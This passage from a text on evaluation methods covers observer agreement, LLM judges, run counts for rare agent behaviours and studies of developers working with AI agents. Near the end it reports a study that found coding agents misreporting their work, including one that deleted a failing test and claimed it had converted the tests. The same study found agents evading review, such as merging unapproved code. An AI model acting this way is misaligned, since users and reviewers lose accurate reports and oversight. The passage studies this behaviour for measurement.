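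## Agreement between observers and the number of sessions needed

METR's doubts about its AI analysts also apply when one person reads one transcript, because another reader might have reported something else, and another run might have gone differently. Evaluators can measure both kinds of variation once they turn their records into countable labels.

### From a record to labels

Researchers call this work coding. The coder divides the record into segments, defines categories, and assigns each segment to one. All these choices affect the count. Suppose the airline's agent refuses a refund in three messages and then pays it. If each message is a segment, the record contains three refusals. If the whole conversation is one segment, it contains none, or one "partial refusal" if the coder has defined that category.

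Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to choose segments that suit the question. An evaluator can recognise a timeout from a single tool result but needs the whole conversation to see that an agent contradicted itself. When a language model does the coding, it tends to overlook things in the middle of long segments. An "other" category for unexpected behaviour also helps, as does requiring the model to cite the passage behind each label, because LLM judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

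Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, cut speech into much finer steps. Their participants thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. To take an invented example, a player with 1, 2, 4 and 6 might say, "Four times six, twenty-four... two minus one... times one." The coder writes this as a path:

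{1, 2, 4, 6} → {1, 2, 24} → {1, 24} → {24}

Each set contains the numbers still available, and each arrow is one operation. The scheme can't record a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here", because the player doesn't say which numbers to multiply, even though a teacher might find that remark the most useful thing the player said.

### Different evaluators, different problems

In a usability test, the labels are usually problems, such as "thought 'non-refundable' applied to the seat". Evaluators write down whatever they consider a problem, usually without a fixed list. Different evaluators of the same session report different problems, a finding called the evaluator effect.

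*The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) describes a study in which four evaluators separately analysed the same four recorded sessions. Together they detected 93 problems. Only 20% of these were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one.

Researchers usually measure the effect with any-two agreement, which is the number of problems two evaluators both found divided by the number that either found. If one evaluator of the refund form lists ten problems, another lists eight, and three are on both lists, their agreement is 3 / (10 + 8 − 3) = 20%. With more than two evaluators, researchers average the figure over all pairs.

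Hertzum and Jacobsen, in *The evaluator effect* (2003), reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between pairs of evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The studies covered thinking aloud and two methods in which evaluators inspect a product without watching users, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both experienced and novice evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

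Some of the lowest agreement figures come from Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which teams work independently on the same product. In the first, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar. According to Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one problem appeared on all four teams' lists. Two of the teams shared two problems out of 100, and average agreement was about 4%. But the teams chose their own methods, tasks and participants. If one team asks people to add a birthday and another asks them to print a month, their lists will differ even if nobody overlooks anything.

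Sauro collected 33 figures for agreement between evaluators, with a median of 27%. He counts nine from studies in which the evaluators watched the same participants and gives their median as 59%, but his table marks ten, with a median of about 51%. The median of the other 23 is 17%, which matches the figure in MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* for studies with few controls. Watching different sessions therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement, but evaluators who watch the same people still agree on only about half of what they find. In MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, agreement was 41% among four evaluators who coded the same 16 think-aloud videos.

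A later evaluation in Molich's series also used recordings, with 19 experienced professionals analysing videos of five users (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014, *What you get is what you see*). Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each evaluator reported 33% of the problems found by their group in the moderated condition and 32% in the unmoderated condition. For problems that at least one evaluator called critical or serious, the averages were 50% and 40%. These percentages depend partly on group size, because each extra evaluator can add problems to the group's total.

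### Missed problems or false ones

When two evaluators give an airline very different lists of problems, the airline has to decide whether to combine them. The combined list is better than either one if the evaluators' only mistakes were problems they missed. But if they also reported things that trouble nobody, it will contain the false reports from both.

Hertzum and Jacobsen find some basis for both views. They blame the effect partly on vague evaluation procedures and partly on criteria so loose that evaluators can accept anything as a usability problem. They recommend several evaluators as the simplest way to cope with the effect, which nobody can completely remove. Sauro suggests that differences between evaluators can be a strength, because the aim is a better product and several viewpoints catch more problems.

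The 1998 figures suggest that evaluators are much more likely to report some problems than others. If each evaluator had had a two-thirds chance of noticing each of the 93 problems, all four would have found about 20% of them, as they did. But only about 10% would have appeared on just one list, instead of 46%. The calculation doesn't show whether a problem on just one list was a subtle one that three people missed or a harmless pause that one person over-interpreted.

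Severity ratings are better evidence that evaluators differ in how they judge problems as well as in which ones they notice. Of the problems that several evaluators reported in the 2014 study, up to 24% in the moderated sessions and 30% in the unmoderated ones were rated critical by one evaluator and minor by another. Those evaluators had all noticed the problem, so an incomplete search can't explain the difference in their ratings.

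Some disagreement also arises when researchers compare the evaluators' lists of problems. If one evaluator writes "button label unclear" and another writes "hesitates before submitting", the researchers have to decide whether these are the same problem. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed defined how its researchers made this decision. A stricter rule lowers the measured agreement without any change in what the evaluators saw.

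The airline can often find out why evaluators' reports differ by showing each evaluator the moments that only the others reported. If an evaluator then says she missed the traveller's confusion, her search was incomplete. If she watches the clip and sees no problem, she and the others disagree about what counts as a problem.

### Agreement that chance would produce

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between observers who sort the same segments into the same set of categories. For example, two observers might read 100 transcripts and decide whether the airline's agent gave in to pressure in each one.

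| | Second observer: yes | Second observer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observer: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| First observer: no | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 94% of the transcripts. But each says no 93% of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. The agreement to expect by chance is the probability that both say yes plus the probability that both say no:

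pₑ = 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8698

Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with this figure:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the observers achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. If the behaviour had been common, with both observers saying yes to 47 transcripts and no to another 47, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

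Raw agreement also rises when observers divide the record into smaller segments. If they label each of the 20 messages in every transcript, they have 2,000 segments. With the same four shared yeses and six disagreements, their raw agreement is 99.7%, although they are no better at recognising the behaviour. Kappa changes little, to 0.57.

Kappa doesn't suit the problem lists of a usability test, because nobody can count the problems that both evaluators failed to report. Any-two agreement avoids this by ignoring the cases where both said no. In the table it would be 4 out of 10, or 40%. A report that gives only one of 94%, 0.54 and 40% can easily mislead, because all three describe the same labels. Publishing the four counts is safer.

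### Can a language model do the coding?

Two observers can agree and both be wrong. In Im's test of forbidden changes to airline bookings, the standard LLM judge passed all 11 violations that people had found. A second copy of that judge would probably have agreed. To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs labels more trustworthy than the judge's.

The usual measures are precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Dubois and colleagues built a judge to find refusals that had an F1 of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, although only one person supplied the labels. They consider refusal fairly objective, and for more subjective categories they recommend several human raters who haven't seen the judge's labels.

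Human raters may not agree enough to serve as a standard. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language models, four experts rated several aspects of how the models worked together. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two observers, was 0.398 for grounding, which covers faults such as stating a wrong count without confirming it. If a judge disagrees with most of the experts on a category like this, the judge may be wrong, or the category may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

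LLM judges also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the same final answers from teams of agents, along with the correct answers and the same definitions of failure. The judges differed over why runs had failed. They saw only the final answer from each run, which may have been too little to identify the cause. Agreement would also have been hard to interpret, because models can agree when they share a bias. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour text from models similar to themselves.

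### Nearly 5,000 think-aloud recordings

Automatic coding makes large studies of human participants possible, as the Game of 24 study shows. Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 640 people to think aloud over ten problems each, and another 60 to work without being asked to talk. They removed recordings that had technical faults or contained nothing relevant to the task, and excluded participants entirely if most of their recordings had these problems. This left 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

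A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then wrote code that turned each transcript into a graph of the steps the player considered. A program checked the graphs for mistakes, such as using a number that was no longer available, and had the model correct them up to five times.

Two of the researchers also coded 50 randomly chosen attempts by hand. All seven language models tested agreed with the human coders less than the human coders agreed with each other, though for the best three the two ranges overlapped considerably. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 attempts, so one person would need 816 hours for the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than two hours and cost $74.

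Some of the results don't depend on the model's coding. The game recorded whether each answer was correct, and people solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. People who thought aloud took 125.1 seconds on average, about seven more than those who weren't instructed to talk. They also solved fewer problems, 49% compared with 53%, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

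Other results depend heavily on which model does the coding. When Claude did it, players who set themselves one intermediate goal, such as making 12 first, succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 53% for players who set none. Such patterns were weaker or not significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick did the coding. Those two models made more errors that the program could detect, so Claude's coding may be the right one. Still, this is an evaluator effect among language models, and a researcher who used only one model wouldn't have noticed it.

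The method works well for counting how often people try multiplication across thousands of attempts. It is less reliable for deciding whether a particular player had a goal in mind. A check on 50 attempts also can't show how well the coding works on unusual ones.

### A shared list of failures

Teams that study AI agents could compare results more easily if they used the same categories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) proposes such categories for systems in which several agents work together. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes how Cemri and colleagues analysed 150 transcripts with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and failures to check the work. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.88. The full collection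 contains more than 1,600 labelled transcripts from seven systems.

That is much higher than the 0.398 for grounding, so people can evidently agree on some failures of agent teams. But the figure applies only to the particular experts and transcripts involved, so anyone who gives the same definitions to a language model has to measure that model's agreement separately.

The list has since been used in just this way. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*

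A 2026 study applies the original definitions and instructions unchanged, but with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations after a new kind of training, while design failures stayed at about 88%. The same judge labelled both sets, so a general tendency to find too many faults wouldn't by itself explain the fall, but it could explain the high rate of design failures. Dubois and colleagues advise rechecking the whole procedure whenever the judge model changes.

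### Why most flags for a rare behaviour can be wrong

Suppose the airline's agent gives in to pressure in 2% of runs. An LLM judge flags 90% of those runs, and also flags 5% of the runs in which nothing improper happened. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gave in | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Agent did not give in | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

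Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%. The judge is fairly accurate, but runs without the behaviour are so common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags.

An evaluator can easily miss this during validation. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced sample of labels, which makes sense because 100 runs picked at random would contain only about two real cases. But in a sample of 100 runs with the behaviour and 100 without it, the judge will flag 90 of the first group and five of the second, so its precision will appear to be 95%.

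The flags also exaggerate how often the behaviour occurs, at 6.7% instead of 2%. If t is the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged runs is t × d + (1 − t) × f. Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (share flagged − f) / (d − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This correction works only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true false-alarm rate is 4%, the corrected rate is 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the corrected rate is 0.8%. If a check of 100 clean runs produced five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, the formula would give a negative rate.

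For a behaviour this rare, it is better to have people read all 67 flagged runs. They would find the 18 real cases but not the two that the judge missed. Reading another 100 unflagged runs would give them only about a one-in-five chance of finding either of those two.

### Where the five-user rule comes from

Suppose each participant has a probability p of running into a certain problem. The probability that she doesn't is 1 − p. If participants are independent, the probability that none of n participants runs into it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is:

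1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant has a 0.31 probability of revealing a given usability problem, five participants will reveal an expected 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems. The value 0.31 is an average that Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer calculated from a set of usability projects in the early 1990s. It became the basis of the popular advice that five users are enough.

The arithmetic is right, but critics of the rule object to using one average for all problems. If half the problems in a form affect 57% of travellers and the other half affect 5%, the average is still 31%. Five travellers will reveal over 98% of the common problems but only about 23% of the rare ones, which is 61% overall instead of 84%. Almost all the missed problems are rare, and one of them may be the most serious, such as the form rejecting names with an accent.

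Estimates of p from small tests also tend to be too high, because they leave out problems nobody ran into. After a test with one participant, every known problem has a detection rate of 100%.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices each problem that occurs. The professionals in the 2014 study each watched five users and reported about a third of the problems their group found. For the refund form, adding a second evaluator may therefore uncover more problems than adding a sixth traveller. Testing with five travellers is a sensible way to find common faults before redesigning the form and testing it again, but it can't show that no serious problems remain.

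### How many runs an agent test needs

The same formula applies to an agent that sometimes misbehaves. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the evaluator needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 31% of runs | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of observing a rare behaviour at least once is about 3 divided by the rate at which it occurs. More runs are needed if the judge misses some cases. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs and the judge catches 90% of cases, it takes 332 runs, rather than about 300, to have a 95% chance of at least one correct flag.

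The calculation also gives an upper bound on how often a behavior occurs when an evaluator has never seen it. After 299 runs without a forbidden refund, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. After only 50 such runs, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

One sighting shows that the behaviour is possible but gives a poor estimate of its frequency. With a true rate of 1%, an evaluator should expect three cases in 300 runs, but none or six would not be surprising. Comparisons need more runs again. To detect a difference between 2% of forbidden refunds with placeholder names and 6% with realistic ones, the airline can use a standard approximation:

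n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 370 runs of each version. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Three hundred runs are not 300 participants

A test with 20 travellers shows something about how travellers vary, because they differ in age, eyesight, language and experience with airlines. Twenty runs of one agent vary because the model's output is partly random, so they are more like one traveller filling in the form 20 times with no memory of her earlier attempts. More runs give a better estimate of what this model does with this scaffold and these requests, but no information about another model or the next version of the same one.

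Repeating the same requests also weakens the formula's assumption that runs are independent. Suppose customers make 100 equally common kinds of request, and the agent always mishandles one kind and never the others, so it misbehaves in 1% of cases. An evaluator who draws 300 requests at random has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but one who picks three kinds at random and runs each 100 times has a 3% chance.

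Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If each task has m runs, and ρ measures how similar the runs of one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of runs is:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the example, the runs of each request are identical, so 300 runs give only as much information as 300 / 100 = 3 independent runs. Six runs of each of 50 tasks, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between runs of the same task, give as much as 150. The same problem arises in human data when one person makes several attempts, as in the Game of 24, where 4,947 attempts came from only 541 people.

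For large collections of runs, Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical models that allow for differences between tasks and between AI models. These can keep an evaluator from counting 100 repeats of one easy request as 100 separate successes, but they can't make up for requests that nobody included. With 300 runs, the airline will usually learn more about rare faults from 150 different requests run twice each than from 30 run ten times each. Running each request twice also shows whether the agent's behaviour is at all consistent. To make a claim about agents in general, the airline would have to test several models. Those models would still vary less than the same number of travellers, because developers train many models on overlapping text.

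## Sessions in which people and AI agents work together

In a joint session, the person and the agent both vary, and each reacts to the other. For example, an airline clerk might work with an agent that looks up fares and drafts replies to refund requests. She reads each draft, edits it if she wants to, and decides what to send.

### Should evaluators test the pair or the agent?

The reason to test the clerk and the agent together is that the traveller receives the clerk's reply, whatever the agent drafted. A clerk may ignore a good draft or catch the mistakes in a bad one, so the quality of the draft doesn't determine the quality of the reply. Chen and colleagues distinguish between an agent's capabilities, its interactions with people and its effects on institutions, and they warn that a result at one of these levels may not hold at another. They also separate automating a task from improving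 a person's work, and a test of the agent alone addresses only automation.

But a result for a pair is hard to interpret and goes out of date quickly. It depends on which clerks took part, their training and how long they have used the tool. If the pair sends a wrong answer, the evaluator has to work out whether the clerk or the agent caused it. The pair is also the wrong thing to test if the airline plans to let the agent pay refunds overnight, when no clerk is on duty.

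Suppose an airline's clerks working alone handle 80 of 100 requests correctly, the agent alone handles 90, and the two together handle 85. The agent has improved the clerks' work, but the clerks have also got some requests wrong that the agent would have handled correctly alone. An evaluator who tested only the pair would miss both effects, and one who tested only the agent would tell the airline to expect 90 correct answers. If a person will make the final decision, the evaluator should test the pair, but also needs the other two scores on the same requests to interpret the result.

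### What only a joint session shows

A joint score for a person and an AI agent also does not show how they worked together. A recording of the session can show four kinds of event that a test of either one alone would miss.

| Event | Example at the airline | What the recording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for something | The clerk pastes in the traveller's email but not the fare | Whether she forgot the fare or expected the agent to look it up |
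| The agent makes an assumption | It drafts a refusal as if the ticket were non-refundable | Whether a fuller request would have prevented this |
| The person checks | She opens the reservation before she sends the reply | Whether she doubted the draft or opens every reservation |
| One corrects the other | She tells the agent the real fare, or the agent points out that she misread a date | Whether she would have noticed the error without the agent |

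The order of events also matters, because a clerk who opens the reservation after sending the reply has checked it too late to help the traveller. A simulated clerk could produce requests and corrections, but the evaluator would learn little about when real clerks choose to check.

### Feeling faster and being slower

The best-known controlled study of such pairs is METR's trial with software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and were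 paid $150 an hour. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
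| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Times recorded for the tasks | +19% |

On these figures, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 19% increase accounts for task difficulty. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts.

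The developers also reported the recorded times themselves, writing down how long they had spent on each task. The gap is therefore between two kinds of self-report, the minutes noted for each task and an overall impression at the end. The task-by-task figures are more trustworthy because the developers didn't have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues also found a similar slowdown when they measured the outcome in other ways.

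The developers knew which tasks were long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about how AI would affect the time a task took. An airline that asks its clerks whether the agent saves time could get an equally confident wrong answer.

### What the screen recordings added

Task times don't show how developers spent the extra minutes, so Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. They then discarded recordings that were badly broken, that showed a developer breaking the rules on AI use, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

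When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. The screen was also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took only 4% of their time, too little to explain the slowdown by itself. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

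The recordings also showed that developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the labelled tasks where they were allowed to. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. The labels also describe only what was on the screen, so when the screen was idle, the developer could have been planning the next change or could have stepped away.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Most of these concern how well the tools suited the developers and their projects, so the same tools might have sped up a newcomer to a small project. The researchers caution against relying on any single explanation, because the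 trial was too small to test them separately.

Early evidence also suggested that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of such changes on their own, but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. An evaluator who scored only the core would have judged the agents capable and missed the work they left for the developer.

### When people refuse to work without AI

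METR (2026) later reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI now saves time, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

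METR also considers the figures unreliable because some developers and tasks were left out. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably also made people choosier.

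A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take the same time without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so the average saving is 20%. If she submits only the eight, the measured saving is 5%. Adding a thousand developers who chose their tasks the same way would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 20%.

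Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did unrelated work while the agent was running. If a clerk handles three requests while the agent drafts a reply to a fourth, the evaluator has to decide how much of her time to count toward each request.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. That seems right if developers can tell which tasks AI would help with most. But they misjudged AI's overall effect in the 2025 trial, so the tasks they withheld may not have been as favourable to AI as they supposed. Either way, the follow-up is weak evidence about the size of any gain.

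METR is considering several changes to the design. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but would be less like the developers' own work. Each developer could instead work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would reduce the task selection problem but would probably drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI. Shorter sessions with higher pay might keep more of them. The airline has an advantage because it can assign requests to clerks at random, as long as the clerks can't quietly pass the hard ones to a colleague.

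### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Experts may gain little from AI because they already know their work. Beginners have more to learn, but two studies of beginners in biology had different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory work with or without AI help. The two groups had similar previous experience, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. Of the people with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

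If the groups were about equal in size, there were roughly four successes against five. With so few, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. By the approximation used earlier for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The result does rule out that AI of that period made the whole sequence easy for beginners.

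In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% with ordinary internet access to over 17% with AI. The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives is for an odds ratio, and 17% is closer to three and a half times 5%. On one of the tests, people with AI did no better than people without it.

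The two results can both be true. A participant at a computer can copy an answer from the model, but in a laboratory she has to do the work by hand and notice when it goes wrong. In the computer study, novices with AI often scored close to the model alone, and sometimes above it. Scores close to the model's would be expected if participants mostly passed on its answers. Higher scores suggest that they chose between answers or corrected them. An evaluator would have to look at the sessions themselves, not just the total scores, to tell which happened.

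### Watching developers work with agents

Two recent studies looked closely at sessions. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each. The developers used their own tools and thought aloud, and the researchers asked them questions as they worked. Because the developers chose their own tasks, these sessions were closer to a field study than to a controlled test.

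Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. When they wanted something different, five of them told the agent and four edited the code themselves. One of those four said that editing by hand saved him from explaining everything again later. Three other participants, working in unfamiliar areas, let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched what it did and tested the results. Two of these three rejected extra software that the agent tried to install. Another developer was annoyed when the agent changed a file he was editing.

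Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control agents instead of "vibing", or trusting the output without careful review. The sessions show that experienced developers can control agents, and how they do it. They are weaker evidence of how often developers do so when alone, since a developer may well read changes more carefully while a researcher is watching and asking about their workflow. In the study's separate survey of 99 developers, respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, but this figure is self-reported.

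Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, arranged much more in advance. In March 2026, they gave ten experienced developers the same six tasks in an unfamiliar golf competition tracking application of about 67,000 lines of code. The developers all used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two hours and 15 minutes. The researchers separated three kinds of evidence: what developers wrote to the agent, what they did on screen, and what they could explain afterwards.

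This separation matters most for checking. A developer who runs the tests herself has checked the work, but one who writes "make sure this works" has only asked for a check, which may not have happened. The researchers also recorded whether the developer gave the agent a reason, such as an error she had seen. For on-screen activity, they distinguished between watching the agent work, reading its reply and inspecting its changes before accepting them.

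Performance was the number of automated tests passed, out of 136. Understanding was a score out of 14 for explaining the process and the solution in the first two tasks, with the explanation of the solution marked against the developer's own code. Qiao and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, so that five people counted as high and five as low:

| Group | People | Tests passed | Understanding | Time spent watching the agent work |
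|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% |
| Many tests, low understanding | 1 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Few tests, high understanding | 1 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% |
| Low on both | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% |

The developer who passed 112 tests and scored 0 said, "I didn't really look at any files." This person would have ranked above the best group's average on a test of the finished code alone, but the score of 0 would matter to an employer who needs someone to repair the code later.

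Qiao and colleagues also report that the groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. The evidence for this is limited. The single developer with no understanding asked for a check in 29.5% of prompts, and the one who passed few tests but understood them asked in 6.5%. In the two groups of four, the low group asked in 20.0% of prompts and the high group in about 17%, a figure derived by subtraction from the published averages. The low group also spent the most time reviewing the agent's changes, so its members didn't leave all the checking to the agent.

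The split exaggerates some differences. Two participants who passed 67 and 65 tests were put in different groups. Excluding the one who scored 0, developers with "low" understanding averaged only about two points less than those with "high" understanding. The researchers say the patterns they found don't generalise beyond the ten participants, and the categories are probably more useful to other evaluators than the group averages.

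The participants in this study rarely opened the code, and even the group that read the most spent only 7.7% of its time on it. They seem to have read far less than the developers who reviewed every change, although the 7.7% excludes time spent inspecting the agent's edits, which was counted separately. Newer models may have made people more trusting, but the participants also had little reason to check the code, because the golf application belonged to somebody else and they would never have to maintain it. A clerk who handles invented refund requests has a similarly weak reason to check them. The developers, however, had an interview after each task, so by the second task they knew that someone would ask them to explain their code.

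### Talking to the evaluator while talking to the machine

Screen recordings don't show why a developer accepted a change, so an evaluator might ask her to think aloud. Thinking aloud is harder when the task is itself a conversation. A clerk who types a request to an agent is already putting her thoughts into words. If she first tells the evaluator what she wants, she may notice that she has left out a detail such as the fare, and write a better request than she otherwise would have. If the agent takes spoken commands, it may also treat a remark to the evaluator as an instruction.

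Having the participant talk afterwards avoids both problems, but she then needs something to remind her what she was thinking. Ji and Rau tried using the chat history as the reminder in a test of a voice agent. The figures from their study of 60 people, which Hertzum includes in his review, show that little was lost by waiting.

| | Talking during the task | Talking afterwards, with the chat history |
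|---|---|---|
| Total time | 19.34 minutes | 19.04 minutes |
| Remarks per person | 22.1 | 19.3 |
| Remarks that explain something or state a problem | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Remarks that recommend a change to the design | 21.8% | 14.5% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically reliable. Reviewing the chat history didn't produce more explanations, although getting more explanations is often the reason for having people talk afterwards. Its advantage was that nobody had to talk over the conversation.

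A chat history contains only what each side sent. It would not remind the clerk of a sentence she typed and deleted, or of the reservation she opened in another window to check the fare. For a session like hers, the evaluator could use the chat history as the main reminder and add short screen recordings of the moments when she checked something or changed a draft.

Researchers also combine thinking aloud during a task with further comments afterwards, as in *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026), a study of developers' conversations with Copilot. The researchers reminded developers to keep talking and gave guidance if they hadn't succeeded after five minutes. The guidance would make success rates a poor measure of how developers manage without help, but it kept the conversations going long enough to study. Most evidence on thinking aloud comes from a few regions of the world. *Applying Think-Aloud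 in ICTD* (2025) examines whether the method works elsewhere, using sessions with 20 teachers in rural Côte d'Ivoire who had received a chatbot two weeks earlier.

### Records of sessions that nobody arranged

All these participants knew they were being studied. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem and can cover far more sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an LLM judge to search about 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest came from Transluce, where Zhang works.

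*Overselling* means the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than the transcript supports. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the set of tests. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakens a review or monitoring process without the user's permission, for example by merging code that nobody has approved. The judge called a case severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

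| Severe cases | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Zhang summarises the result as around 2% for each behaviour in 8,600 sessions, but that rate applies only to the public dataset. The rate across both collections is about 1%. The difference between the collections is much too large to be chance, and it could come from the users, the models, the kind of work or the instructions users gave their agents. Neither figure can serve as a general rate for coding agents. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different set of tasks.

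The rates also depend on the judge. Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which makes the cases it reports more believable but may cause it to miss others. The judge is given only the transcript, so if a developer had told a colleague that the agent could merge the code, the agent would appear to have acted without permission.

These records contain what the user typed, but not what she did elsewhere. When the agent said that it had converted the tests, she may have believed it, or she may have run them and found one missing. We also can't tell how the same work would have gone without the agent, because people were not randomly assigned to use it. The trial with developers could estimate the difference an agent made, but not how often agents mislead people in everyday work.

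The airline can use its logs to plan joint sessions. If the logs contain drafts in which the agent claims to have checked a fare that it never looked up, the evaluator can put the same claim into a joint session, with a fare known to be wrong, and count how many clerks open the reservation before they press "send".

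## Which methods of human-factors testing carry over to AI agents

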